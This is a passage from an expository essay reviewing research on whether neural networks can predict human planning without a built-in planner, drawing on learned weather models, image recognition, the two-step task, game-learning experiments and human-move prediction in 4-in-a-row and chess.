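Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. One version of the training data left out every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, another version left out the same amount of data at random but kept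 the strong cyclones. Two more versions each left out strong cyclones from a single ocean region. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on the full data and five on each reduced version, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 5 in ERA5.

| Training data | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
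| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same as with complete data |
| Strong cyclones removed throughout the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the western Pacific | All tested storms there intensified; 3 of 13 forecasts about as good as with complete data |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic | All tested storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

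Even when the forecast began with a storm that was already past the 988 hPa threshold and still growing, the networks trained without strong tropical cyclones wrongly predicted that it would weaken. They forecast ordinary weather as well as the other networks did, so the usual average scores did not reveal the problem.

The regional results are more encouraging because a network could forecast a strong Atlantic cyclone after learning from strong cyclones elsewhere. Learning from storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures did not help, probably because those storms form and grow by a different process. A model that predicts people's behavior might likewise handle a situation new to one person if others in the data have faced something similar. It would have more trouble with a plan that nobody in the data had needed to make.

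Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way. But they tested only one network and one kind of extreme weather, and later models are considerably more accurate.

### Record-breaking heat

Removing storms artificially is one way to test extrapolation. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead collected real events that broke every record from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and month. The year 2020 supplied 162,751 heat records over land. (A large heatwave counts many times, because each grid point and time gives a separate record.)

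Across all weather conditions, GraphCast and another learned model, Fuxi, predicted temperature better than the physics-based model HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking events, HRES beat both of them and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this pattern to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

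Wessel and colleagues dispute the comparison. All three learned models give a single forecast, and a network trained to reduce squared error favours the average of the possible outcomes. If the old record is 38°C and tomorrow is equally likely to bring 34°C or 40°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37°C. The network will therefore not predict a record even if its internal calculations give one a 50% chance. Pangu-Weather was trained to reduce absolute error, which favours the median outcome, but the median also stays below the record whenever a record is less likely than not. HRES calculates one possible course of events, so it will sometimes reach 40°C. A test restricted to days when a record was broken therefore favours HRES.

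Zhang and colleagues had tried to guard against this. In one test they shifted the forecasts up and down before counting which ones exceeded the record, so that a forecast could signal a record without reaching it. HRES still did better. But shifting a single forecast can't recover the information it leaves out about the range of outcomes.

The learned models also did better on records when Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS ensemble on the Brier score, the squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with between 9% and 17% for WeatherNext 2.

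The size of this advantage depends on which record of the actual weather researchers use. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational data contain 795,818, but the two share only 317,268. The learned ensembles had worse Brier scores than the IFS at some lead times, including three days, when judged against ERA5. They again did better than the IFS when judged against 5,778 weather stations, though the gap was smaller. At those stations, 50 to 52% of records were hotter than every learned forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS.

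The station results make it hard to argue that learned models in general are worse at record heat. But they cover only one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say the results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A record temperature at one location may also be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away, so predicting it is a weaker test than predicting a type of storm that appears nowhere in the data.

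Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the IFS ensemble did. But it underestimated the strongest winds. ERA5 also underestimates them, which suggests that part of the model's error comes from its training data.

Good average performance can also hide failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall, but not for the rare storms that turned suddenly. A model of a person could similarly perform well on average by predicting routine choices, yet fail on unusual ones.

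### Predicting weather without copying its mechanism

One test of whether a learned model reproduces the atmosphere's mechanism uses the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors in a chaotic system. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest and spread to larger scales, so better measurements eventually do almost nothing to extend a useful forecast. If errors of every size instead doubled every two days, a starting error 1,000 times smaller would extend the forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days.

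In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed earlier findings by Tobias Selz and George Craig that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in the learned models small errors grew at the same moderate rate as large ones.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the difference to the training data, which leave out fast, small-scale processes. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour network's forecasts showed something close to it but were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison alone doesn't establish the cause, because the one-hour network also feeds its output back 24 times as often, so its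 errors have more chances to accumulate.

A simpler system, with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes, allowed a cleaner test. Networks trained only on the slow variables mostly lacked the butterfly effect, even with the shortest time step. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step reproduced something like it, but predicted the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks trained on the slow variables with long steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned models capture the average influence of small-scale processes without simulating them, and so avoid the errors a simulation would amplify.

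Soares considered physical simulation as a way to make predictions and rejected it because it would take too much computation. In weather forecasting, a coarser model takes less computation and can also be more accurate. This supports Dewey's suggestion that an approximate model of a person, at the level of thoughts and habits, could be enough.

Other findings confirm that the networks do not simply reproduce the equations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one network to run backwards, and it estimated past weather with some skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. When a computer runs the equations backwards, the calculation breaks down almost at once because tiny errors grow rapidly. Sun and colleagues found that, within about 200 km of the centre, forecast cyclones did not obey the balance between pressure and wind that holds in real ones, even when the networks had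 been trained on the complete data.

The networks have done more than memorise sequences of weather maps. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam in which learned models responded realistically to small local disturbances unlike anything in their training data. Networks can learn part of how the atmosphere behaves while differing from it in other respects.

### Orbits without the law of gravitation

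Weather has no single short law against which to check a network. Planetary motion does. According to Newton, two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The same formula explains both the shape of an orbit and the force on the planet at each point of it.

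Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict planetary trajectories accurately, then tested whether its predictions relied on Newton's law. Their inductive bias probe gives a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates. Here the new task was to predict the force on a planet. A network that relied on Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict forces correctly elsewhere.

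The network did not extrapolate in this way. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's force predictions. The formula it produced made no physical sense.

Predicting orbits accurately doesn't require Newton's law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The result shows that a network can make accurate predictions without the expected mechanism, or at least without a form of it that the network could use for a related task. The network may still contain some trace of Newton's law, and researchers would have to examine and alter its internal activity to find out.

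Vafa and colleagues found that models that scored better on such probes also did better when trained further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws. A network that predicts a planner's usual moves from some other pattern may fail when the task changes, as the lookup table did when the wall moved.

### How a planner differs from the atmosphere

People and the atmosphere are both too complicated to simulate in full, but both are partly predictable from a simpler description. A person may be easier to predict in one respect, because small disturbances change a storm's path, while a competent planner corrects for many of them. A driver who needs to catch a flight will take another road if the usual one is closed, so an observer who knows the goal can predict that the driver will reach the airport without predicting the route.

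That advantage depends on knowing the goal. The atmosphere has no goal, so Taylor's worry about a predictor that plans well toward the wrong goal doesn't apply to weather forecasting. When a weather model places a storm over the wrong city, the error isn't part of a plan. The safety record of learned forecasts is therefore weak evidence about the safety of systems that carry out the human actions they predict.

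Over six hours, the weather at a point depends mostly on conditions in the surrounding region, so AIFS passes information between neighbouring grid points. A planner, however, can respond to an obstacle long before reaching it. In the four-square maze, moving the wall from between C and D to between B and D changes the best first move from A, although neither wall touches A. In a large maze, a closed passage hundreds of squares away can reverse the best first move. A predictor that looks only at the robot's surroundings will miss the effect of distant obstacles, however many ordinary routes it has learned from.

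The largest difference between weather and human planning is that weather data record the intermediate steps. The atmosphere passes through a series of states, and ERA5 contains an estimate of each one, so AIFS can learn a ten-day forecast as forty short predictions, with a recorded answer for every step. A mathematician may think for two weeks and then write down a single line. If a network's training data contain only the question and that line, the network has to learn the reasoning in between without any recorded steps to imitate.

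## Vision and the brain as precedents

Image recognition data has the same gap as the mathematician's single line. A training example pairs a photograph with a label such as "cat" but does not record how anyone got from one to the other. Networks learned to recognise images anyway, and Dewey took this as a hint that they could learn to plan. He took another hint from the human brain, a network of neurons that already plans.

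### From hand-designed to learned image features

Until about 2012, most image-recognition systems relied on features, numerical summaries of an image that researchers designed by hand. One of the best known is the histogram of oriented gradients, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 as a way to find pedestrians in photographs. It works in four steps:

1. For each pixel, the program measures how quickly the brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom. If it changes by 30 one way and 40 the other, the edge at that pixel has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the ratio of the two numbers gives its direction.
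2. The program divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and adds up the edge strengths in each cell, with a separate total for each of nine ranges of direction.
3. It rescales the totals within each group of four neighbouring cells, so that a shadow makes little difference.
4. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high sum means "pedestrian".

A window of 64 × 128 pixels yields 3,780 numbers. Training determined only the weights in the last step. People designed all the earlier steps, and they decided that edges matter more than exact brightness.

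In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, against 26.2% for the best competitor, which used hand-designed features. The network took in raw pixels and learned all of its roughly 60 million weights in training. Many units in its first layer came to respond to edges in particular directions, much like the features Dalal and Triggs had written by hand. Within a few years, learned networks had replaced hand-designed features in most of the field.

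The designers still supplied one important piece of structure, the convolutional layer, which also appears in the value iteration network. The first layer applied 96 small filters at regular intervals across the image, using about 35,000 weights. A layer of the same size with a separate weight for every input-output pair would have needed more than 40 billion. Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in the others.

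Later networks dropped most of this structure. The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, cuts an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and lets every square exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but slightly more accurate than the best convolutional networks when trained on about 300 million. Other researchers soon got good results from the smaller set by training on cropped, recoloured and blended copies of the images. This method puts some knowledge back by hand, because people have to know, for example, that a cropped picture of a cat still shows a cat.

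A network can do without much built-in structure if it gets enough data. Guez and colleagues saw the same pattern in mazes, where the general-purpose network needed more training to catch up with the value iteration network. But records of long thought are much scarcer than photographs. Three hundred million decisions that each took an hour would take about 34,000 years of uninterrupted thinking. A network that has to predict people needs records of people, although one that only has to plan well can practise on its own. If Soares was right that vision needs no serial thought, that also makes vision an easier case.

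### Telling planning from habit

The brain seems a more direct precedent, because people plan. But they also act out of habit, which can lead to the same action as a plan. Psychologists therefore distinguish model-based choice, a form of planning in which a person uses a transition model to work out where each action leads, from model-free choice, in which a person repeats whatever has brought rewards.

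*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced what is now called the two-step task, a test that separates the two. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials in a brain scanner. Each trial begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to, say, a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so people have to keep learning, while the 70/30 split stays fixed.

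The most informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose somebody values both screens at 0.5, chooses A, lands unexpectedly on blue and wins. She raises her value for blue to 0.6. If she now works forward through the transition model, she gets

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and switches to B, which is more likely to take her back to blue. A model-free chooser simply credits A with the win and picks A again. The two strategies also disagree when a rare transition ends without a reward:

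| Transition | Outcome | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare | Reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common | No reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare | No reward | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both model-free and model-based learning. Rewards made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In the best-fitting model, the median person weighted model-free values at 61% and model-based values at 39%. The scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning alone.

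### Why the test is ambiguous

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that a program can produce the model-based pattern without working out any consequences. One of the simulated programs learns a rule with four entries: choose A after a reward on green or a failure on blue, and choose B after a reward on blue or a failure on green. After a rewarded rare transition from A to blue, the program picks B, as a planner would. The rule is the two-step task's equivalent of the lookup table for the maze.

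The four-entry rule can be detected because it reacts only to the most recent trial. A subtler program is built on the assumption that one screen is currently better. It estimates which one from the whole run of recent wins and losses, then makes the choice that goes with that estimate. This is called a latent-state strategy because the program infers a fact about the task that it can't observe. Its choices looked like a planner's even when Akam and colleagues traced the influence of events several trials back. They could distinguish the two strategies only by fitting complete models of both to the choices.

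People also have little reason to plan in the original task. Akam and colleagues' simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no benefit from planning in its simulations. In a simplified version, with an 80/20 split and a larger difference between the screens, the planner won 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner 59.4%. The latent-state program did about as well as the planner.

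The 39% that Daw and colleagues measured may instead be too low. In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare found that people who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no model-free influence. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit-follower, and found that many participants did misunderstand the task.

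*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task that occasionally swaps the common and rare transitions. After a swap, a fixed rule that picks the first choice based on which screen is rewarding stops working, while a planner only has to update its transition model.

### A network that behaves like a planner

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) uses the two-step task to argue that model-free training can produce model-based behaviour. A recurrent network represents the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, and the training method represents dopamine, a chemical that signals unexpected rewards. At each step the network receives the current screen and its last action and reward, so its activity can track recent events.

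Wang and colleagues trained the network on many episodes of the task with an 80/20 split, then froze its weights, so any further adaptation had to come from changes in its activity. The frozen network tended to switch after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner would. Its reward expectations followed those of a model-based program closely (r² = 0.89) and those of a model-free program hardly at all.

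The designers built in recurrent connections, a gated memory, the reward input and a training schedule of related problems, but they did not supply a transition model or a search procedure. Without either, the network learned to make about the same choices as a planner on a small problem.

Wang and colleagues' network may not have contained a planning computation, however. They ruled out one simpler explanation by tracing the influence of earlier trials, but the latent-state program passes that kind of test too. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on a two-step task and compared their choices with those of several candidate programs. The planner and the latent-state program both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state program predicted the networks' choice probabilities from trial to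 trial. With more training, the networks' internal activity moved closer to the latent-state solution.

This result comes from a conference poster about one small task, which a network can handle by storing one response for each of two hidden situations. It still shows that planner-like behaviour in the two-step task is weak evidence of planning, in both networks and people.

### A network that decides when to imagine a route

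Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, started from the same kind of recurrent network and added the ability to sample an imagined sequence of actions, called a rollout, from the network's own policy. In a navigation task, the network learned when to imagine a route before moving.

Imagining takes time, so it is worthwhile only when the network's choice is uncertain. Suppose there are two routes, a wrong turn wastes ten seconds, and an imagined trip takes one second and always gives the right answer. If the policy already picks the right route 95% of the time, imagining saves half a second on average, which is less than the second it takes. If the policy picks the right route half the time, imagining saves five seconds on average. Jensen and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why people think longer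 in some situations than in others.

The designers built in the ability to imagine a sequence, and the network learned through training when to use it. The network therefore falls between a hand-written planner and a purely learned policy. This design fits Christiano's expectation that a simple learned model might control other computational machinery. It is also a small example of choosing what to compute, which Taylor thought essential.

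### How fast the brain simulates

Evidence from the brain suggests that animals and people step through possible futures. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe recordings from rats that pause at a fork in a maze. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, each normally fire when the rat is in a particular place. During the pause, the cells for places further along each path fire in sequence, and these sequences correspond closely to the route the rat then takes.

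Researchers use magnetoencephalography (MEG) in people to measure the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In one MEG task, people learn a loop of nine objects, then judge offers such as "start at the taxi, collect animals, stop at something red". Each animal on the way adds two points and each other object subtracts one, so a path past three animals and two other objects is worth four. Among people who seemed to plan, brain activity before the answer reflected a step-by-step trip around the loop. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* uses this task to test a newer network model.

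Kuperwajs and colleagues report that such sequences run at two speeds. In the fast ones, simulated steps come 40 to 200 milliseconds apart. A slower process takes about 800 milliseconds per state and probably corresponds better to the conscious experience of planning. A ten-step route would take 0.4 to 2 seconds at the fast rate and about 8 seconds at the slow one. Nobody yet knows whether the two processes serve different functions.

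According to the rule of thumb, developers can train a network directly on anything a person does in 100 milliseconds. At these speeds, the fastest simulation completes two steps in that time, and the slow one completes only an eighth of a step. If the brain plans by simulating steps like these, it reuses the same circuits. The closest artificial counterpart is a network that can run for many steps, such as the recurrent networks of Wang and Jensen and their colleagues.

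### What evolution may have supplied

The brain shows that a network of neurons can plan. The conclusion that artificial networks can learn to plan from data also assumes that ordinary training will find suitable connections. But the brain's connections come from hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well as from each person's learning.

Training can fail to find a solution even when a network is capable of learning it. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a puzzle from the 1940s, in which a monkey chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hides food. After six trials, two new objects replace them. Experienced monkeys need only one trial to learn which object hides the food. The network could learn this too, but only 14 of 50 copies with the same design reached the best performance.

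The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that learning within a lifetime explains much less of animal behaviour than AI researchers tend to assume. Foals walk within hours of birth, and young spiders can hunt without being taught. He argues that the genome contains rules for wiring a brain that can already do a lot and can learn the rest quickly. The human genome is too small to specify every connection individually. It holds about 6 billion bits, and listing the brain's roughly 10^14 connections at 37 bits each would take about 600,000 times as many.

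This limit doesn't rule out an innate planner, because a planning procedure is short enough to fit in the genome. The value iteration update takes one line of code, and a full tree search takes a few hundred. As far as storage space goes, people could be born with a planning procedure or acquire one.

In 2016, Brenden Lake and colleagues made a related argument based on the amount of experience needed to learn. They cited an Atari game on which a network trained for the equivalent of 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as long as a professional player had practised, but scored less than a tenth as much. They argued that people learn faster partly because they start a new game with basic ideas about objects, causes and other people's goals.

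How much the objection from innate structure weakens Dewey's argument depends on what evolution supplied. If it supplied a ready-made planning procedure, the brain is a precedent for systems with a built-in planner. If it supplied only memory, recurrent connections and a reward signal, it gave the brain nothing that designers don't already give artificial networks. Either way, evolution found its solution by trial and error, without the understanding of planning that Soares thought human designers would need first. The objection is therefore mainly about efficiency. Dewey was counting on models that learn efficiently, which rules out a search on the scale of evolution.

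### Learning new games as fast as people

A recent experiment suggests that a network can get its head start from data instead. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems as they learned unfamiliar video games. Joshua Tenenbaum co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 critique.

The human data came from 32 people who each played six games in a brain scanner, with nine levels per game. The games took place on small grids of coloured squares, and players had to discover what each colour did. Botos and colleagues gave the same information as text to eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The models could reread their earlier reasoning, and their instructions included general hints about how grid games work. Their weights stayed fixed, so they had to learn each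 game from the record of play in their input.

Three other systems served as comparisons. One was a model-free network, and another, EfficientZero, learned a transition model and used it for a built-in Monte Carlo tree search. The third, EMPA, planned with a simulator and started with a hand-coded list of the kinds of rules that the games could have. The main measure was the number of steps before the first win on each level. Botos and colleagues calculated how far each system's distribution of steps lay from the human one, with 0 meaning no difference:

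| System | Built-in planner? | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Closest reasoning model | No | 0.28 |
| Most distant reasoning model | No | 0.65 |
| EMPA | Yes, with hand-coded knowledge of possible rules | 0.49 |
| Model-free network | No | 3.07 |
| EfficientZero | Yes | 3.22 |

EfficientZero's planner did not make up for starting each game with no prior knowledge. EMPA, which combined a planner with knowledge of the rules, solved 64% of levels, close to the 75% that people solved under somewhat different conditions. Reasoning models, which are networks whose knowledge came from training on text, solved between 11% and 65%.

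The models behaved less like people after their first win. On later wins at the same level, people needed a median of 32 steps and the reasoning models between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one in their chain of thought. This was less common in larger models and almost never happened in the DeepSeek family.

These results weaken the claim that fast learning requires innate or hand-coded structure. They don't show that a network can learn fast without prior knowledge, because the models had already trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it by people describing games, goals and plans. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for what the models had learned from that text.

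Botos and colleagues showed each model the game states that a person had seen and recorded the model's internal activity before it produced any output. They then fitted a linear model to predict the person's brain activity from these recordings. The reasoning models' activity predicted it about ten times better than the activity of the model-free network or EfficientZero did. But it is easy to read too much into this result, because the correlations were small. Even in the visual areas, where they were highest, they reached at most about 0.10, which explains 1% of the variation in a very noisy signal.

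In further tests, shuffling the order of the recordings made the predictions much worse, so the match followed the game from moment to moment. Adding hints about the rules or cutting the history of play to a tenth of its length made almost no difference. Botos and colleagues conclude that the models and the brain represent the current state of the game in partly similar ways, and that the match doesn't reflect planning or reasoning. To compare planning, researchers would have to record a model while it plays, but its game would soon diverge from the one the person in the scanner played.

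## Predicting human choices with and without a built-in planner

Recorded games avoid this problem. Researchers can compare a model's prediction with the person's move at each position the person faced, so a wrong prediction doesn't change the positions that follow. If Dewey was right, a network trained on such records should predict new moves about as well as a hand-written planner fitted to the same people.

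### Ten million games of 4-in-a-row

*Improving a model of human planning via large-scale data and deep neural networks* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2022) compares predictions of human choices with and without a built-in planner in the game 4-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The data are 10,874,547 games against a computer opponent, with about 83 million moves, from a mobile app. The researchers kept 5% of the games for the final test. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, and most positions after the opening appeared only once in the data, so a predictor could not rely on having seen the same position before.

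The hand-written planner combines a heuristic function with a tree search. The function scores a position by adding up a weight for each pattern in it, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. The search then looks ahead, always continuing from the line of play that currently seems best for both sides. Suppose black has two candidate moves with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The search examines white's replies to the first and finds one that lowers that move's score to 0.3. The second move now leads, so the search continues from there. To imitate human error, the planner adds random noise to the scores, skips some patterns at random and drops low-scoring moves from the tree. Fitting it to people means adjusting the weights and the settings for these errors.

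This planner was a strong baseline. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a model of the same kind to predict people's moves, response times and eye movements. Fits of the model also indicated that people look further ahead as they become more skilled, so the game requires planning.

The network received only the positions of the pieces, as 72 zeros and ones, and gave a probability for each of the 36 squares. It had no heuristic function, search or description of how to win. Its designers built in only one rule, that nobody can play on an occupied square. They trained 25 versions with between 5 and 80 hidden layers and stopped enlarging the network when its results barely improved.

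The largest network correctly predicted 41.71% of the moves in the test games, against 34.88% for the planner. Its average log-loss was 1.87, against 2.17 for the planner, which means that the network typically gave the person's move a probability of about 15% and the planner gave it about 11%.

The network predicted people's choices better than the planner partly because it captured habits unrelated to planning. People often open in a corner, especially the upper left one, although it offers no strategic advantage. The network learned this preference from the data, but the planner had no setting that could represent it. The researchers found such gaps by looking for positions where the two models disagreed most. They then gave the planner an adjustable preference for opening in each corner, which improved its predictions slightly.

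A second gap did involve planning. The planner often failed to block an opponent who was about to complete a line, because it scored attacking moves elsewhere so highly that it pruned the defensive move before searching it. People and the network rarely made this mistake. Adding a weight for immediate threats improved the planner the most, but reduced the difference in log-loss between the planner and the network by only about a tenth. A third change, which rewarded lines that no longer had room for four pieces, did not improve it further.

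The planner therefore predicted choices less accurately than the network partly because its designers had described people incompletely. A better hand-written planner might predict as well as the network, and the network might be doing some look-ahead. Neither possibility affects Dewey's conclusion much, because in this game a network without a hand-written planner did better than a planner that researchers had refined over several years.

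### Strong chess engines are poor predictors of people

Chess is a harder test because it is more complex and its players range from beginners to professionals. Each player on Lichess, a free chess website, has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the time. The average rating is about 1500, and a tenth of players are rated above 2000.

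McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, first tested whether existing chess programs could predict human moves. One was Stockfish, which combines a tree search with a hand-written scoring function and plays far better than any person. Of 15 versions with different limits on search depth, the stronger ones were generally better at predicting the moves of players of almost every rating, including weak ones. Chess websites commonly limit search depth to produce weaker opponents, but the resulting mistakes differ from those people make.

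McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained Maia, a set of nine networks that learned from human games without any tree search. Each network learned from players in a different band of ratings and was most accurate near that band. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, later replaced the set with a single network that receives the ratings of both players. They tested it alongside the earlier systems on the same positions from rapid games, in which each player typically has about ten minutes:

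| Predictor | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest version tested | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Stockfish predicts strong players' moves more accurately than weaker players' because strong players find the best move more often. Even for strong players, though, it is less accurate than all the networks, and trails Maia-2 by about nine percentage points.

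This comparison is partly unfair to planners, because Stockfish has a planner but no information about how people play, while Maia and Maia-2 learned from millions of human games. A fairer test adds search to a network trained on human games.

### Search held close to a human policy

In the first result of this kind, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported that adding tree search made Maia's predictions of human moves worse, and they left it out. But in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a tree search to the same Maia networks and got better predictions. The results are compatible because Jacob and colleagues controlled how far the search could move away from the human policy.

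Let τ(a) be the probability that the cloned policy gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the value that the search finds for it. The aim is a new policy π that favours valuable actions but stays close to τ. One way to express this is to maximise

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)]

The first sum is the expected value of the chosen action. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the price of moving away. Setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

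π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose the cloned policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second move's search value is higher by 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the second move's weight becomes 0.4 × e^0.5 = 0.66, while the first's stays at 0.6. Dividing by their sum gives the second move a probability of about 0.52, so it narrowly becomes the predicted move. A smaller λ makes the prediction respond more strongly to the same difference in search value. With λ = 2, the second move's probability would rise only to 0.41, and with λ = 0.02 it would rise to 0.99.

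Monte Carlo tree search only approximates such an objective. In the version that Jacob and colleagues used, each trial follows the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (n(a) + 1)

where N is the total number of trials so far at that position, n(a) is the number that tried action a, and c is a constant. The probability of a move is its share of the trials. A large c spreads the trials in nearly the same proportions as the human policy, and a small c concentrates them on the moves with the highest values. For a fixed number of trials, c therefore does roughly the job of λ. The match isn't exact, partly because tree search corresponds to an objective that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from τ to π.

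Jacob and colleagues ran 50 trials per move. They used three of the Maia networks, each predicting players in its own rating band, and a network trained on professional games of Go:

| Players | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
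| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

In the table, search improves every network's predictions when it stays close to the human policy and worsens them when the human policy has little influence. It helps least and hurts most in predicting weak players' moves, presumably because it finds advantages that they overlook. A strong player is more likely to see that the second move in the example is better by 0.1, so shifting the prediction towards that move is more often correct for strong players.

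The pattern supports Soares to some extent. Stronger players probably plan more deeply, and a planner improves predictions of their moves more than it does for weaker players. The improvement was also larger when a Maia network predicted players rated above those it had learned from, so a little search changes the network's choices somewhat as experience changes people's. Jacob and colleagues report signs that accuracy improves further in slower games, where players have more time to calculate.

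But the largest gain in the table is 1.1 percentage points. For players rated about 1900, the network predicted 53.2% of moves without search and 54.3% with the planner. If a system needed a built-in planner to predict people who plan, removing the planner should have lowered accuracy much more.

Search made a far bigger difference to how well the networks played. With some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the version without it and still predicted people more accurately. Without search, the Maia network trained on players rated about 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them in all but the fastest games. It matches slightly more than half of their moves, but some of its other moves are errors they would have avoided by calculating. As with the conventional network in the 28 × 28 mazes, accuracy on single moves is a poor measure of the quality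 of a whole game.

Jacob and colleagues found a similar effect in Diplomacy, a board game where seven players move at the same time. Ordinary tree search doesn't work there, so they used another search method with the same kind of penalty for departing from the cloned policy. This system predicted people's moves about as accurately as the cloned policy alone and played much better.

### Larger networks and a shared test set

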